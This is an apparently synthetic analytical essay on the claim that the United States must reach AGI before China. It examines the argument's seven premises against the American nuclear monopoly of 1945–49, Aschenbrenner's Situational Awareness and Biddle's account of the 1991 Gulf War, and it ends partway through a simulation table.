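# The argument that the United States must build AGI before China, and its critics

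## The argument, its steps and who makes it

Many American officials, AI executives and analysts hold that the United States must build artificial general intelligence (AGI) before China does, because the first state to have it will be able to dominate the others. They use this claim to argue for more data centres and limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, and against laws or pauses that would slow American companies. Many critics agree that AGI may come soon and that a world under Beijing's control would be bad, but they mostly dispute the steps that lead from one to the other.

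AGI here means an AI system that matches or exceeds human performance on most cognitive tasks. Definitions vary. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025), a study for RAND Europe and the Centre for Future Generations, counts only "economically useful cognitive work", so a system could qualify while still failing at tasks with no economic value. The study also notes that some researchers avoid the term. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. An intelligence explosion is the rapid rise in AI capability that would follow if AI systems did AI research.

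Experts use "superintelligence" for a future kind of AI that outperforms people across a wide range of tasks, as Financial Express noted in *Trump's UN Speech*. The word has recently gained a second meaning. On 22 September 2026 President Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American government documents would replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". An American official who talks about leading in super intelligence may therefore mean only leading in AI.

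### The seven premises

At its strongest the argument runs as follows.

1. AGI is near, near enough that today's policy affects who builds it first.
2. The first country to build it can widen its lead, because AI will do the work of improving AI.
3. The lead will last long enough to matter.
4. The leader can convert it into military and economic power.
5. That power is decisive even against a rival with nuclear weapons.
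6. Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance.
7. The winner will control what it builds.

So the United States should race.

Some of these steps can fail without defeating the argument. The first, about when AGI will arrive, is an example. Negele and colleagues, who reviewed forecasts and technical trends up to November 2025, put a plausible window for AGI at 2030 to 2040 or possibly earlier, and stress how uncertain that is. But if the other steps held, even a one-in-five chance of AGI within the decade would justify a very large effort. A long wait would weaken the argument more. Mateusz, who examined it in early 2025 at the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that the longer the project takes, the more the winner will depend on accidents and surprises.

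The argument can still hold if premise 2, on AI improving AI, is false, provided premise 3 has other support. The United States might stay ahead simply because it has more compute (the chips and computing power that train and run AI models). But even if AI does improve AI, the lead disappears if a rival can steal the best model or copy much of its ability by training on its outputs (a technique called distillation), and the later premises depend on that lead.

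How long the lead must last depends on premise 4. Six months is ample if the leader needs three months to turn a better model into a usable weapon, but nearly useless if the armed forces need five years to buy and field one. A defence of either premise therefore proves little unless it also addresses the other. Negele and colleagues conclude from their review that AGI could fundamentally change the distribution of economic and military power, but that conclusion doesn't cover how quickly this would happen. Stefan Bauschard, a commentator who supports keeping up with China, asks in *The Race to What?* (2026) how a marginal advantage in models becomes military domination, and why factories, energy, minerals, alliances and logistics should count for so little by comparison.

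Premise 5 is the most demanding. China has nuclear weapons and could probably retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack, which strategists call a second-strike capability. To be decisive, AI would have to let the United States find and destroy those weapons, stop them in flight, or pressure Beijing into giving way without a fight. If AI can do none of this, the United States might still gain a stronger hand in negotiations or better odds in a conventional war. Those gains may be worth a good deal of money, but they are worth much less than dominance and justify taking much less risk.

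If premise 5 fails, the United States would gain less by winning the race, but it would also have less to fear from losing, which advocates of racing seldom mention. If nuclear weapons would still protect China from an America with AGI, they should also protect America from a China with AGI. The protection wouldn't be quite equal, since China's arsenal is much smaller and a given technical advance might put it at risk sooner. But an advocate who says that losing the race means subjugation, and then reassures Beijing that its deterrent will keep it safe if it loses, has to explain why America's deterrent wouldn't do the same.

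Premise 6 is a comparison, so someone can accept that Chinese dominance would be worse than American dominance and still want neither. Few people in Washington would dispute the premise as a statement of American national interest. As a broader statement about what is good for everyone, it depends on who in the United States would hold the power and what would restrain them. Mateusz lists among the dangers of a race that a small group of officials and AI developers could gain effective control, at the expense of the democracy the race was supposed to protect.

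If premise 7 is false, the whole argument fails. A country that cannot control its AGI gains no lasting advantage from building it first, and may have brought forward a disaster for itself and everyone else. Bauschard points out a tension with premise 5, asking why we should assume the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength. An advocate can answer that an AI's power to defeat an enemy is separate from its tendency to disobey its operator, and that engineers may manage to build a powerful AI that obeys. That is a fair answer, but it depends on the success of unfinished research, and a race leaves less time to finish it.

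Even if all seven premises are true, it doesn't quite follow that the United States should race. Mateusz splits the argument differently, into four theses that can fail separately. They are that AI could in principle give a superpower the means to dominate, that the United States could get there soon enough to justify the cost, that doing so would be good for the United States, and that racing remains its best option even after its rivals react. People usually debate the last thesis and take the other three for granted. The reaction matters because China might respond to an American crash programme by starting its own, trying to hinder the American one, or, in the extreme case, striking first. The usual reply is that China will race whatever the United States does, so American restraint would achieve nothing. If that is wrong, an American race may help create the rival that was used to justify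 it.

### Decisive advantage, and leads that compound

The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied the concept behind premise 5 in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as a lead in technology and other assets "sufficient to enable" its holder "to achieve complete world domination". Advocates of racing tend to use milder terms. Mateusz quotes "robust military superiority" from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, and "decisive economic and military advantage" from the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and treats both as equivalent to Bostrom's term. This seems unjustified, at least for Amodei's phrase, because a country can have robust military superiority without complete world domination if its rival keeps a working nuclear deterrent.

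Mateusz observes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed each time to secure the political outcome it wanted. These cases are strong evidence against the idea that superior power lets a country impose its values with tolerable losses. They are weaker evidence against narrower aims, because American forces overthrew the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks and failed later, in what they tried to build. None of the three wars bears on whether AI could disarm a nuclear power.

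Premise 2 explains why anyone would expect AI to yield an advantage on Bostrom's scale when steam engines, aircraft and computers did not. Chris Brose, the president of Anduril, which makes autonomous and AI-driven weapons, gave a version of it in a podcast interview that the columnist Marc Thiessen quoted in *The AI danger that matters most?* (Washington Post, September 2026). Thiessen wrote that during the Cold War the United States could have closed a gap in long-range missiles by building missiles faster. Brose thinks AI is different: "There's such a thing as losing a lead that is never recoverable." Each generation of AI helps to build the next, so the country with the better generation improves faster, and the other never catches up.

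Self-improvement alone could turn a short lead in time into a large lead in capability. Suppose two countries follow the same path of AI progress, but one is six months behind. If capability, on whatever scale, doubles every *D* months, a lead of *L* months makes the leader's systems 2^(*L*/*D*) times as capable as the follower's. With a doubling time of a year, a six-month lead makes them about 1.4 times as capable. If AI then takes over AI research and cuts the doubling time to one month, the leader's systems will be 2⁶, or 64, times as capable as the follower's once the leader has spent six months in this faster phase.

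That is a startling change, and this part of Brose's point is right. But the follower is still only six months behind, since it reaches each level six months after the leader did and then improves exactly as fast as the leader had. The lead would grow in months only if something else happened, such as the leader using its better systems to acquire compute faster than the follower can or to sabotage the follower's work. Theft and distillation tend to shrink the lead. A ceiling on progress would too, since the follower would eventually reach the same level.

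"Never recoverable" is therefore a stronger claim than the mechanism alone can support. An intelligence explosion would create a period in which a short lead gave an enormous advantage, and the leader would have to use that advantage before the period ended. Nobody knows how long the period would last, or whether it would happen at all. Mateusz points out that the argument has yet to establish what conditions would start recursive self-improvement (AI repeatedly building its own more capable successors), what its limits would be, and whether it would produce the kind of power the argument requires.

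### Three conclusions that people confuse

People who say that America must win can mean at least three different things, and they don't need the same premises.

In the most ambitious version, the United States should seek dominance by obtaining a decisive strategic advantage and using it, or at least holding it in reserve, to determine what kind of world order prevails. This version requires every listed premise except perhaps premise 2.

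A more modest aim is to deny dominance to China. This version of the argument assumes only that China could do great harm if it got far ahead. The United States wouldn't need a large lead itself. Parity would be enough, and in principle a credible threat of retaliation or an agreement that both sides could verify might be too. Both countries can achieve this aim at once, which isn't true of dominance. Chinese statements often take this form. President Xi Jinping said in July 2026 that no single country should dominate AI, according to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them ‘globalist scheme’*. Victor Gao, vice-president of a Chinese think tank, went further and said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to NDTV Profit's *'Iron Dome Wouldn't Matter If China Wins AI'*. But if one country builds a large lead only to deny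 dominance to the other, its rival can't distinguish that from an attempt to dominate.

The remaining conclusion is that the United States should hold a lead so that it has time to be cautious. A country that is comfortably ahead can stop to test a dangerous system without losing first place to someone less careful. This version does not need premise 5, because its aim is to gain time, not victory. It depends heavily on premise 3 and on an unlisted condition, which is that the leader must actually use its lead to slow down, since that is the reason for having it. An eight-month lead allows at most eight months of delay before the follower catches up. Amodei defends a version of this position.

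Winning can also have a commercial meaning that fits none of the three. In June 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said that the United States would have won if American technology made up about 80% of global compute in five years, as FedScoop reported in *White House AI czar on race with China*. He wanted American products to become the world's standard. A country could reach that market share without building AGI, and doing so would not disarm its rivals.

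### From Good's machine to the White House

The parts of the argument are older than the rivalry between the United States and China over AI. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and he named the result an "intelligence explosion". He added the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell its makers how to keep it under control, so premises 2 and 7 appeared together from the start. Bostrom asked in 2014 whether a single project could use such an explosion to gain power over the world. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that the leader in AI would become ruler of the world, though he added that he would not like to see anyone gain a monopoly. The National Security Commission on AI, created by Congress, warned in its final report of 2021 that China could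 displace the United States as the leading AI power within a decade, but it was concerned more with AI in general than with AGI. According to Mateusz, the full argument, with world dominance at stake, became prominent only in 2024, when Aschenbrenner and Amodei published their essays and another congressional commission called for an AGI programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

By the autumn of 2026 President Trump was making the argument himself, though he mostly stated its conclusion and gave few of its premises. He told reporters on 13 September that "whoever wins AI wins", as quoted in Townhall's *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), and he used nearly the same slogan on social media around the time of his speech at the United Nations. In that speech he rejected international control of the technology and said of super intelligence that "We're going to encourage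 it, not rein it in", as reported in Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech*. The slogan doesn't specify what the winner gains, so it fits both the market share Sacks describes and the world domination Bostrom describes.

The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has been more specific. *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says* (Seth, 2026) reports that he called this the country's "biggest risk" on AI in June. On 8 September he told an audience in Washington that "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this", and indicated that America's large defence budget would then fail to protect it. This is almost exactly premise 5, with China as the winner. In his reported remarks, he does not explain how AI would cancel the American nuclear deterrent. The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China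 wins the AI race* interprets the remarks as also aimed at Americans who object to data centres near their homes. Bessent has also supplied the reply to critics of racing: "We can't pause on AI. China won't pause."

Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, comes closest to the cautious version of the argument. On 4 October Trump confirmed him as head of the Super Intelligence Force, a new White House body that has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The day before, Clayton had told the Wall Street Journal, "The risk of not being first is high," and, "Being first will better enable us to address those risks," as quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump confirms national intelligence chief as new AI czar* (2026). Taken alone, the second remark could justify seeking a lead to buy time, but Clayton had already dismissed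 a pause in a September interview, saying that other countries continue to develop AI, according to WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026). It is hard to see when the United States would be far enough ahead to slow down on this view.

In a further interview on 16 October, after the force's first meeting, Clayton added Russia, Iran and North Korea to the list of competitors and said, "We have to lead and lead responsibly", according to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are ‘Realities’ Of The AI Race*. The longer list makes denial harder, and a bargain with China alone won't be enough if all four rivals matter.

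Brose is the only one of these men who describes how a lead in AI could become permanent. He also says that the country must be as careful as humanly possible while refusing to slow down. His company sells the kind of weapon that an AI arms race would require, which doesn't make him wrong but is a reason to look for evidence elsewhere.

### Where each premise meets a test

The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 tests premises 3 and 4, on how long a country can keep sole possession of a revolutionary weapon and how much it can get from others in the meantime. It also tests premise 5, but in an easy case, because the Soviet Union had no bomb to reply with. In his essay, Aschenbrenner tries to establish premises 2, 4 and 5 by reasoning about what superintelligence could do in a war. Chip export controls bear on premise 3 because they exist to preserve a lead, and the models of the Chinese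 company DeepSeek give some evidence of how well the controls work.

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, tests premise 4 with a lead of months. China's AI Plus plan also tests premise 4, because if national power comes from the spread of AI through an economy, a government and a military, being first to the best model may matter less than the premise assumes. The proposal for an American Manhattan Project tests premises 3 and 5, because a rival can sabotage the leader before the lead becomes decisive. Formal models of the race test premise 7 and the step from the premises to "so the United States should race", because they let the builders trade safety for speed. Anthropic's case for a democratic lead depends on premises 6 and 7, and the slowdown dispute of 2026 is about whether a leader will use its lead to take more care. None of these cases tests premise 1, which can be settled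 only if AGI arrives or fails to arrive for a long time.

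## The American nuclear monopoly, 1945 to 1949

For just over four years the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It tested its first on 16 July 1945, dropped two on Japan that August, and lost its monopoly on 29 August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested a bomb in Kazakhstan. No other modern state has been the only one to hold a fundamentally new kind of weapon, so these years are the best evidence available on what a country can do with such a lead. At first sight that evidence is discouraging, because while only America had the bomb, the Soviet Union tightened its grip on Eastern Europe, Communists seized power in Czechoslovakia, and Stalin blockaded West Berlin.

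### A small stockpile and a bad forecast

The monopoly rested on very few weapons. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* (1993) gives the official count. Gartner's *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, a table in a standard statistical reference work, gives higher numbers, but both show the arsenal staying small until 1948 and then growing fast.

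| Year | Weapons (Department of Energy) | Total yield, megatons (Department of Energy) | Weapons (Gartner) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 6 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 11 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 32 |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 110 |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 235 |

According to the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the Army Air Forces asked in September 1945 for at least 123 bombs and ideally 466, when the country had material for one or two. Hardly anyone knew how short the supply was. Senator Brien McMahon, who wrote the law that put the bomb under civilian control, complained in a 1949 speech that the public could not tell whether the country had five bombs or five hundred, as the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010) recounts.

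American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. In *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the historian Michael Gordin collected forecasts of when the Soviets would build a bomb. General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, told the Senate in November 1945 that a secret Soviet effort would probably need 15 to 20 years. The physicist Leo Szilard estimated six years, and his colleagues Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated five, counting from 1946. President Truman thought the Soviets would "never" manage it, according to War on the Rocks. By July 1948 the CIA considered mid-1953 the most probable date, and its analysts repeated this estimate five days before the Soviet test, as Steury (2005) reports in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. They repeated it again on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the test, in a paper that Burr (2009) cites in his collection of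 declassified documents. Truman announced the Soviet explosion three days later.

The error came mainly from misplaced faith in controls on materials. Groves had secretly cornered 97% of the world's known uranium, and Western governments restricted exports of the equipment needed to process it. Steury describes how analysts explained away evidence that the Soviets were managing despite these controls. In 1947 a chemical works in the Soviet zone of Germany was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the whole United States made three to five tons a year. The only plausible use for the calcium was extracting uranium metal, and it was enough to produce up to 60 tons a month. The analysts decided that the Soviet Union couldn't have that much ore, but it was already mining usable deposits in the Urals.

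The Soviets also had spies in the Manhattan Project, who by Burr's account saved them a year or two. They had the help of captured German scientists, and they knew for certain that a bomb would work. Gordin adds that Stalin could force a ruined economy to put the bomb ahead of everything else. The uranium shortage slowed the Soviet programme considerably, so denying materials to a rival bought some time. But the Americans could not tell how much, and anyone who had counted on the monopoly lasting until 1953 would have been wrong by almost four years. This is a problem for premise 3, that the lead will last long enough to matter, because a leader needs to know roughly how long it has. Gordin thinks the date of the Soviet bomb was much easier to forecast than the arrival of AGI, because the Americans were watching one adversary and already knew the technology in detail. He sees similar obstacles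 in both cases, namely secrecy, which companies rather than armies now impose, and vagueness about what the forecasts refer to.

### What the monopoly bought

American leaders tried to get something in exchange for the bomb, and their most ambitious attempt was a plan to give it up. During the war, the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had argued that the Soviet Union would do everything it could to catch up, and that the Allies should therefore be open about the project. Roosevelt and Churchill rejected this in September 1944, but by early 1946 American officials had come to favor a similar approach. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority to develop atomic energy, which would rely more on transparency and Soviet–American cooperation than on punishment, according to a history by Los Alamos National Laboratory.

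Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman chose to present the proposal to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, made its terms much stricter. He wanted punishments for violators that no great power could veto, and international controls in place before the United States gave up any bombs. Five days later Andrei Gromyko made a Soviet counter-offer to ban atomic weapons and destroy existing stocks. The two sides disagreed about who had to go first. Baruch's plan required the Soviets to open their country to inspectors while America still had bombs, and Gromyko's required the Americans to disarm before they could check what the Soviets were doing.

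Baruch negotiated badly. That winter, Time's *The Inflexibles* described him giving Gromyko three days to agree and treating any suggested change as an outrage. Kihss (1946), in *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, reported that the UN's atomic commission adopted his report on 30 December by ten votes to none. But the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council made the result worthless.

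More tactful diplomacy would probably not have saved the Baruch Plan. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's papers, notes that he launched a crash programme to build the bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. His foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced the plan as a device for preserving the American monopoly. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb, and that Stalin assumed the same of Truman. The country that is ahead has good reason to keep its weapon until it can verify the other side's promises, but to the other side this looks the same as a plan to keep the weapon for good.

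Using the bomb as an unspoken threat worked no better. Secretary of State James Byrnes went to a conference of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 expecting the bomb to make the Soviets more manageable. Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov joked about it, and the conference ended without agreement.

The Berlin blockade was the hardest test of the monopoly. In June 1948 Soviet forces cut the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, and Truman supplied it by air. In July he sent about sixty B-29s to Britain. This was the type of bomber that had destroyed Hiroshima, but none of them had the modifications needed to carry an atomic bomb. That same month he refused to transfer the bombs from the civilian Atomic Energy Commission to the military. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an enormous airlift had shown that it could keep the city going indefinitely.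 Perhaps the bomb helped to dissuade him from shooting down the transports, but it didn't dissuade him from starting the blockade or from keeping it up for eleven months.

A defender of the monopoly can argue that it prevented attacks, a benefit that is invisible because the attacks never came. Events after the monopoly ended provide some evidence for this. Burr argues that having a bomb emboldened Stalin to support North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. But by then Stalin had other reasons for confidence, including the Communist victory in China and the withdrawal of American troops from Korea. And throughout the late 1940s CIA analysts judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to attack the West. Steury says later research has vindicated that judgment. If Stalin had no such attack in mind, the American bomb did little to prevent one.

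### The case for using it in time

Some people thought the United States should use its monopoly before losing it. One was the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later became famous as a campaigner against nuclear weapons. He reasoned that once two hostile powers had the bomb, they would sooner or later fight with it, and that each year of delay would make that war worse. While only one of them had it, he thought, a threat might be enough to bring atomic energy under international control.

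Scholars still disagree over what Russell was recommending. Perkins (1994) takes him to mean that the West should threaten the Soviets with war, and go to war if they did not accept international controls. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, calls this simply preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War against the USSR?* defends him by arguing that the threat was meant to prevent a war. The distinction matters less for judging the policy than for judging Russell's character, because such a threat works only if the person making it is prepared to carry it out, and Stalin had no intention of giving up the bomb he was building.

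In April 1948, Winston Churchill, then out of office, told the American ambassador in London that the West should threaten to raze Soviet cities unless Soviet forces left Berlin and eastern Germany. The mathematician John von Neumann is remembered for wanting to bomb the Soviets immediately.

The United States did none of this, partly because it might not have worked. In May 1949 a committee of officers under General Hubert Harmon assessed the planned atomic offensive against seventy Soviet cities. They expected it to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but not to make Moscow surrender or stop the Soviet army from overrunning Western Europe. The war would have been fought in allied countries, and Britain would have had to lend its airfields. American voters had wanted their soldiers home, and the armed forces had shrunk from about 12 million people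 in 1945 to about 1.5 million two years later. Truman objected to the bomb because it killed women and children. NSC 68, the secret policy review he received in April 1950, rejected a surprise attack on practical and moral grounds.

American restraint outlasted the shortage of bombs, which suggests that the shortage was not the main reason for it. By 1951 the United States had 438 bombs. The Soviet Union had only a handful that it could deliver, according to Burr, and did not produce them in quantity until 1953. The United States was by then fighting a war in Korea that Stalin had approved, and it still did not attack the Soviet Union. This shows that a country can hold a large advantage in a new weapon for years without finding an acceptable way to use it. It doesn't prove that conscience was decisive, because the Soviet army was still in the middle of Europe. Norris (2013) extends the point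 to the whole Cold War in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, writing that the Soviet Union eventually matched every American technical advance and that the United States could neither sustain its superiority nor take advantage of it.

### "Then what?"

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen uses this history to challenge people who want to race to AGI. He supposes that America gets there a year before China, or two at the most, and that everyone else then knows AGI is possible and has a strong motive to steal or copy it. America could try to cripple the Chinese programme by hacking or bombing it, license AGI to Beijing to buy it off, or enjoy a year of very fast economic growth before China catches up. Branwen wants advocates to say which of these they have in mind, and why a real government would do it when easier stopgaps were available.

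He anticipates the reply that the AGIs will think of something, but argues that this doesn't help if the winner has already refused to carry out every plan that would work. His example is von Neumann's plan to bomb Moscow, which might in theory have preserved the monopoly but was never going to happen.

Gwern also thinks the United States would have been better off never putting itself in that position, once it was clear that Germany had no serious bomb project. This is harder to establish, because Soviet physicists had started work on the bomb in the middle of the war and might have finished it without an American example. But Stalin launched his crash programme in the same month as the Hiroshima bombing, so America's success at least sped up the Soviet project.

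Advocates of racing have some good replies. The most modest is that the winner should use its year's lead to work on safety. Leopold Aschenbrenner proposes this in his essay *Situational Awareness*, where he imagines a leader delaying for six months during an intelligence explosion to make sure its systems are safe. That would be a good use of the year, but it leaves open what happens once China has AGI too.

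A bolder reply is that an AI lead would compound, because AI might design better AI, whereas a bomb can't design a better bomb. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of only months could then be decisive. This difference is real, but the American nuclear arsenal shows that growth alone isn't enough. The stockpile grew about 110-fold between 1949 and 1960, from 170 weapons to 18,638. The United States was nevertheless more vulnerable in 1960 than in 1949, because the Soviet Union needed only a few surviving bombs to destroy American cities. To avoid the same outcome, an AI lead would have to let the United States find and disable every weapon its rival might hide.

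If it could do that, the leader might be able to disarm its rival without mass killing, which is the best answer to Gwern. Much of what ruled out von Neumann's plan would no longer apply. A president who would never bomb Moscow might well agree to disable its missiles, and allies would have less to fear if the same systems could also stop an invading army. Aschenbrenner argues that superintelligence could take out a nuclear arsenal in advance, but he promises victory "without taking significant casualties", meaning casualties on the attacker's side. Some of the means he lists, such as drones that threaten a rival's leaders and their families, would raise the old moral objection again.

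A president would need more nerve to disarm China with AI, even without bloodshed, than Truman needed in 1948, when the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb to retaliate with. The president would be relying on an untried method against a country with hundreds of warheads, and if it missed a few of them, American cities could be destroyed.

### Who made the nuclear rules

Aschenbrenner writes that after the race, the United States should "use that lead to enforce safety norms on the rest of the world". He says America handled nuclear weapons this way, offering help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for an international nonproliferation regime, backed by its own military power. In his view, this is the only path that anyone has shown to work.

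The dates count against the claim that the nuclear monopoly let the United States set the rules for nuclear weapons. During the monopoly, the United States proposed international rules in the Baruch Plan, but they were never adopted. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968, almost nineteen years after the monopoly ended, when five countries had the bomb. American and Soviet diplomats jointly chaired the conference that negotiated it, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. The Soviet Union's main reason for cooperating was to keep the bomb out of West German hands. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, likewise describes the limits on nuclear arms as the product of agreements with the Soviet Union, and he wants the United States and China to negotiate similar agreements on AI.

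American power helped limit the spread of nuclear weapons. The United States negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty from a position of strength, with a stockpile that peaked at 31,255 warheads in 1967. Its promises of protection made it easier for West Germany and Japan to do without bombs of their own, and in the 1970s it pressed South Korea and Taiwan into abandoning secret programmes. A leader can evidently secure restraint from allies and weaker states through protection or pressure. But the treaty let the Soviet Union keep its arsenal. The two rivals agreed on rules for everyone else, whereas Aschenbrenner's argument requires a case in which the leader imposed safety rules on its main rival.

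He argues that such an agreement wouldn't hold for AI because either side could break out of it and reach superintelligence first, and the prize would be too great to resist. He may be right, but if AI is so unlike nuclear weapons that Soviet–American cooperation is no guide to it, then the nuclear regime isn't evidence that American enforcement would work either.

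## Aschenbrenner's case that superintelligence decides wars

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of Situational Awareness (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner gives the fullest account so far of how a lead in AI would bring victory in war. He expects superintelligence to be far more usable than the atomic bomb, which gave the United States an advantage that it never found an acceptable way to use.

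Aschenbrenner first argues that once AI is better than the best human scientists, a country could run billions of automated scientists, engineers and technicians day and night to develop weapons. Military technology would then advance about as much in less than a decade as it did in the whole twentieth century. At that pace, a couple of years would take an army from horses and trenches to tanks, a couple more to supersonic fighters and nuclear missiles, and a couple more to stealth aircraft and precision weapons.

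Aschenbrenner then turns to manufacturing. Once robotics is solved, he argues, robots would build more robots, the economy could grow by tens of per cent a year, and the leading country could make millions of missile interceptors and billions of drones. A country without superintelligence would face better weapons and more of them. Aschenbrenner admits that nobody knows the limits of science or how much practical obstacles would slow progress, but he thinks the leader could win even without godlike inventions.

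He is less consistent about how big a lead this takes. In one place he says a lead of one to three years could bring an advantage like the one the United States and its allies had over Iraq in 1991. In another he says a couple of years would mean "complete dominance", even over a nuclear power. And if the intelligence explosion is fast enough, he thinks a few months might be enough, because the earliest superintelligences could shut down a rival's forces by hacking. These claims need separate testing, because hacking could begin at once, while the robot factories would take time to build.

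### How much progress a lead buys

Aschenbrenner doesn't calculate how far ahead a given lead in AI would put a country's technology, but his figures can be used to estimate it. He predicts a century of progress in less than a decade, which means technology moving at least ten times as fast as before. If the leader gets superintelligence *L* years before its rival, and its technology then moves *a* times as fast as usual while the rival's moves at the usual speed, the leader will have gained (*a* − 1) × *L* years of ordinary progress on the rival by the time the rival catches up in AI. At ten times the usual speed, a two-year lead gains 18 years, just short of the 20 to 30 years that he credits to the winners of the Gulf War. At three times the usual speed, it gains four.

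Much therefore depends on the tenfold figure, which he doesn't derive but gets by imagining the twentieth century speeded up. Billions of tireless researchers would speed up the thinking, but weapons research also involves building prototypes and finding out how they fail. If a share *s* of the work can't go any faster, the whole can't speed up by more than a factor of 1/*s*, however fast the rest becomes. To move ten times faster, a country would have to accelerate at least nine-tenths of the work. If a third of it is stuck at the old pace, the limit is three times. Better simulations might replace many experiments, but how many is an engineering question that intelligence alone doesn't settle.

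The leader must then test the weapon, build it in quantity and train people to use it. If that takes *F* years, the weapons its forces have when the rival catches up contain only *a* × (*L* − *F*) years of progress, or none if fielding takes longer than the lead lasts.

| Lead in AI | Speed of progress | Progress in designs | Progress in the field, if fielding takes 12 months | Progress in the field, if fielding takes 18 months |
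|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 10 times | 20 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 2 years | 3 times | 6 years | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 6 months | 10 times | 5 years | none | none |
| 6 months | 3 times | 1.5 years | none | none |

Eighteen months would be very fast for a major weapon. The winners of the Gulf War had a technological lead in equipment that their troops already had and knew how to use, so the right comparison is with the last two columns. A country with a lead of a few months could manufacture almost nothing new in that time, which is why Aschenbrenner's claim about such a short lead relies so heavily on hacking.

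This subtraction understates his case in one respect, because the rival also needs time to field its weapons. Suppose both sides need 18 months and the leader is two years ahead. The leader's new weapons arrive six months before the rival has superintelligence, and the rival's arrive 18 months after. The leader still gets two years of superiority in the field, but they start later than the table implies, and for most of that time the rival has a superintelligence to plan its defence.

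But the two sides may not turn AI advances into weapons equally quickly. A country that is two years ahead in AI but takes five years to field a weapon will field it no sooner than a rival that takes three. Aschenbrenner writes that if China can do one thing better than the United States, it is building things. Robot factories might eventually remove this problem, but the leader would have to build them first, and he says it could take up to a decade for the leader's economy to overwhelm everyone else's.

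### What won the Gulf War

Aschenbrenner's evidence that a 20-year lead is decisive is the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait. He writes that Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and that the coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery. The ground war lasted 100 hours. The coalition lost 292 dead and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks. He attributes the difference to guided weapons, early stealth aircraft, better sensors and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms.

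The military scholar Stephen Biddle also considers the result extraordinary. In *Victory Misunderstood*, Biddle (1996) counts 240 attackers killed out of 795,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War. But his account of the odds differs from Aschenbrenner's. The coalition clearly outnumbered the Iraqis in the theatre as a whole, though not in several of the most important battles, and it had bombed them for almost six weeks before the 100-hour ground war began, destroying about 48% of their tanks.

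He also disagrees about the cause. If technology explained the result, the soldiers with the worst equipment should have suffered most, and they didn't. Two divisions of US Marines fought mainly in tanks from the 1960s, without thermal sights, and lost fewer of them than the Army lost of its modern tanks. In hundreds of mock battles at the Army's training centre in the Mojave Desert, American units with the modern M1A1 had nearly always lost to a home team that played an enemy with T-72s, the best tanks Iraq had at the front.

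Iraqi incompetence could not explain the light losses alone either, since other badly trained armies had inflicted far heavier losses on good ones. Biddle argues that skill and technology multiplied each other, since mistakes that had always been harmful became fatal against the new weapons. Even the Republican Guard, Iraq's elite troops, piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them into the ground. In the flat desert, the piles gave away every position from thousands of metres, and American shells went straight through them. The Guard's outposts also failed to warn the main force that the Americans were coming.

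Biddle tested this explanation with a computer simulation of 73 Easting, a well-documented battle named after a line on the map. In the real battle, an American cavalry regiment destroyed 113 Iraqi armoured vehicles and lost one of its own to Iraqi fire, and probably another to friendly fire. Analysts reran the battle in the simulation, changing one or two conditions at a time.

| Change to the simulated battle | American vehicles lost |
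|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| Iraqis dig in properly and receive warning | almost 50 |
| Iraqis dig in properly but receive no warning | 5 |
| Iraqis receive warning but stay behind sand piles | about 2 |
| Americans lack thermal sights; Iraqis make both mistakes | 16 |
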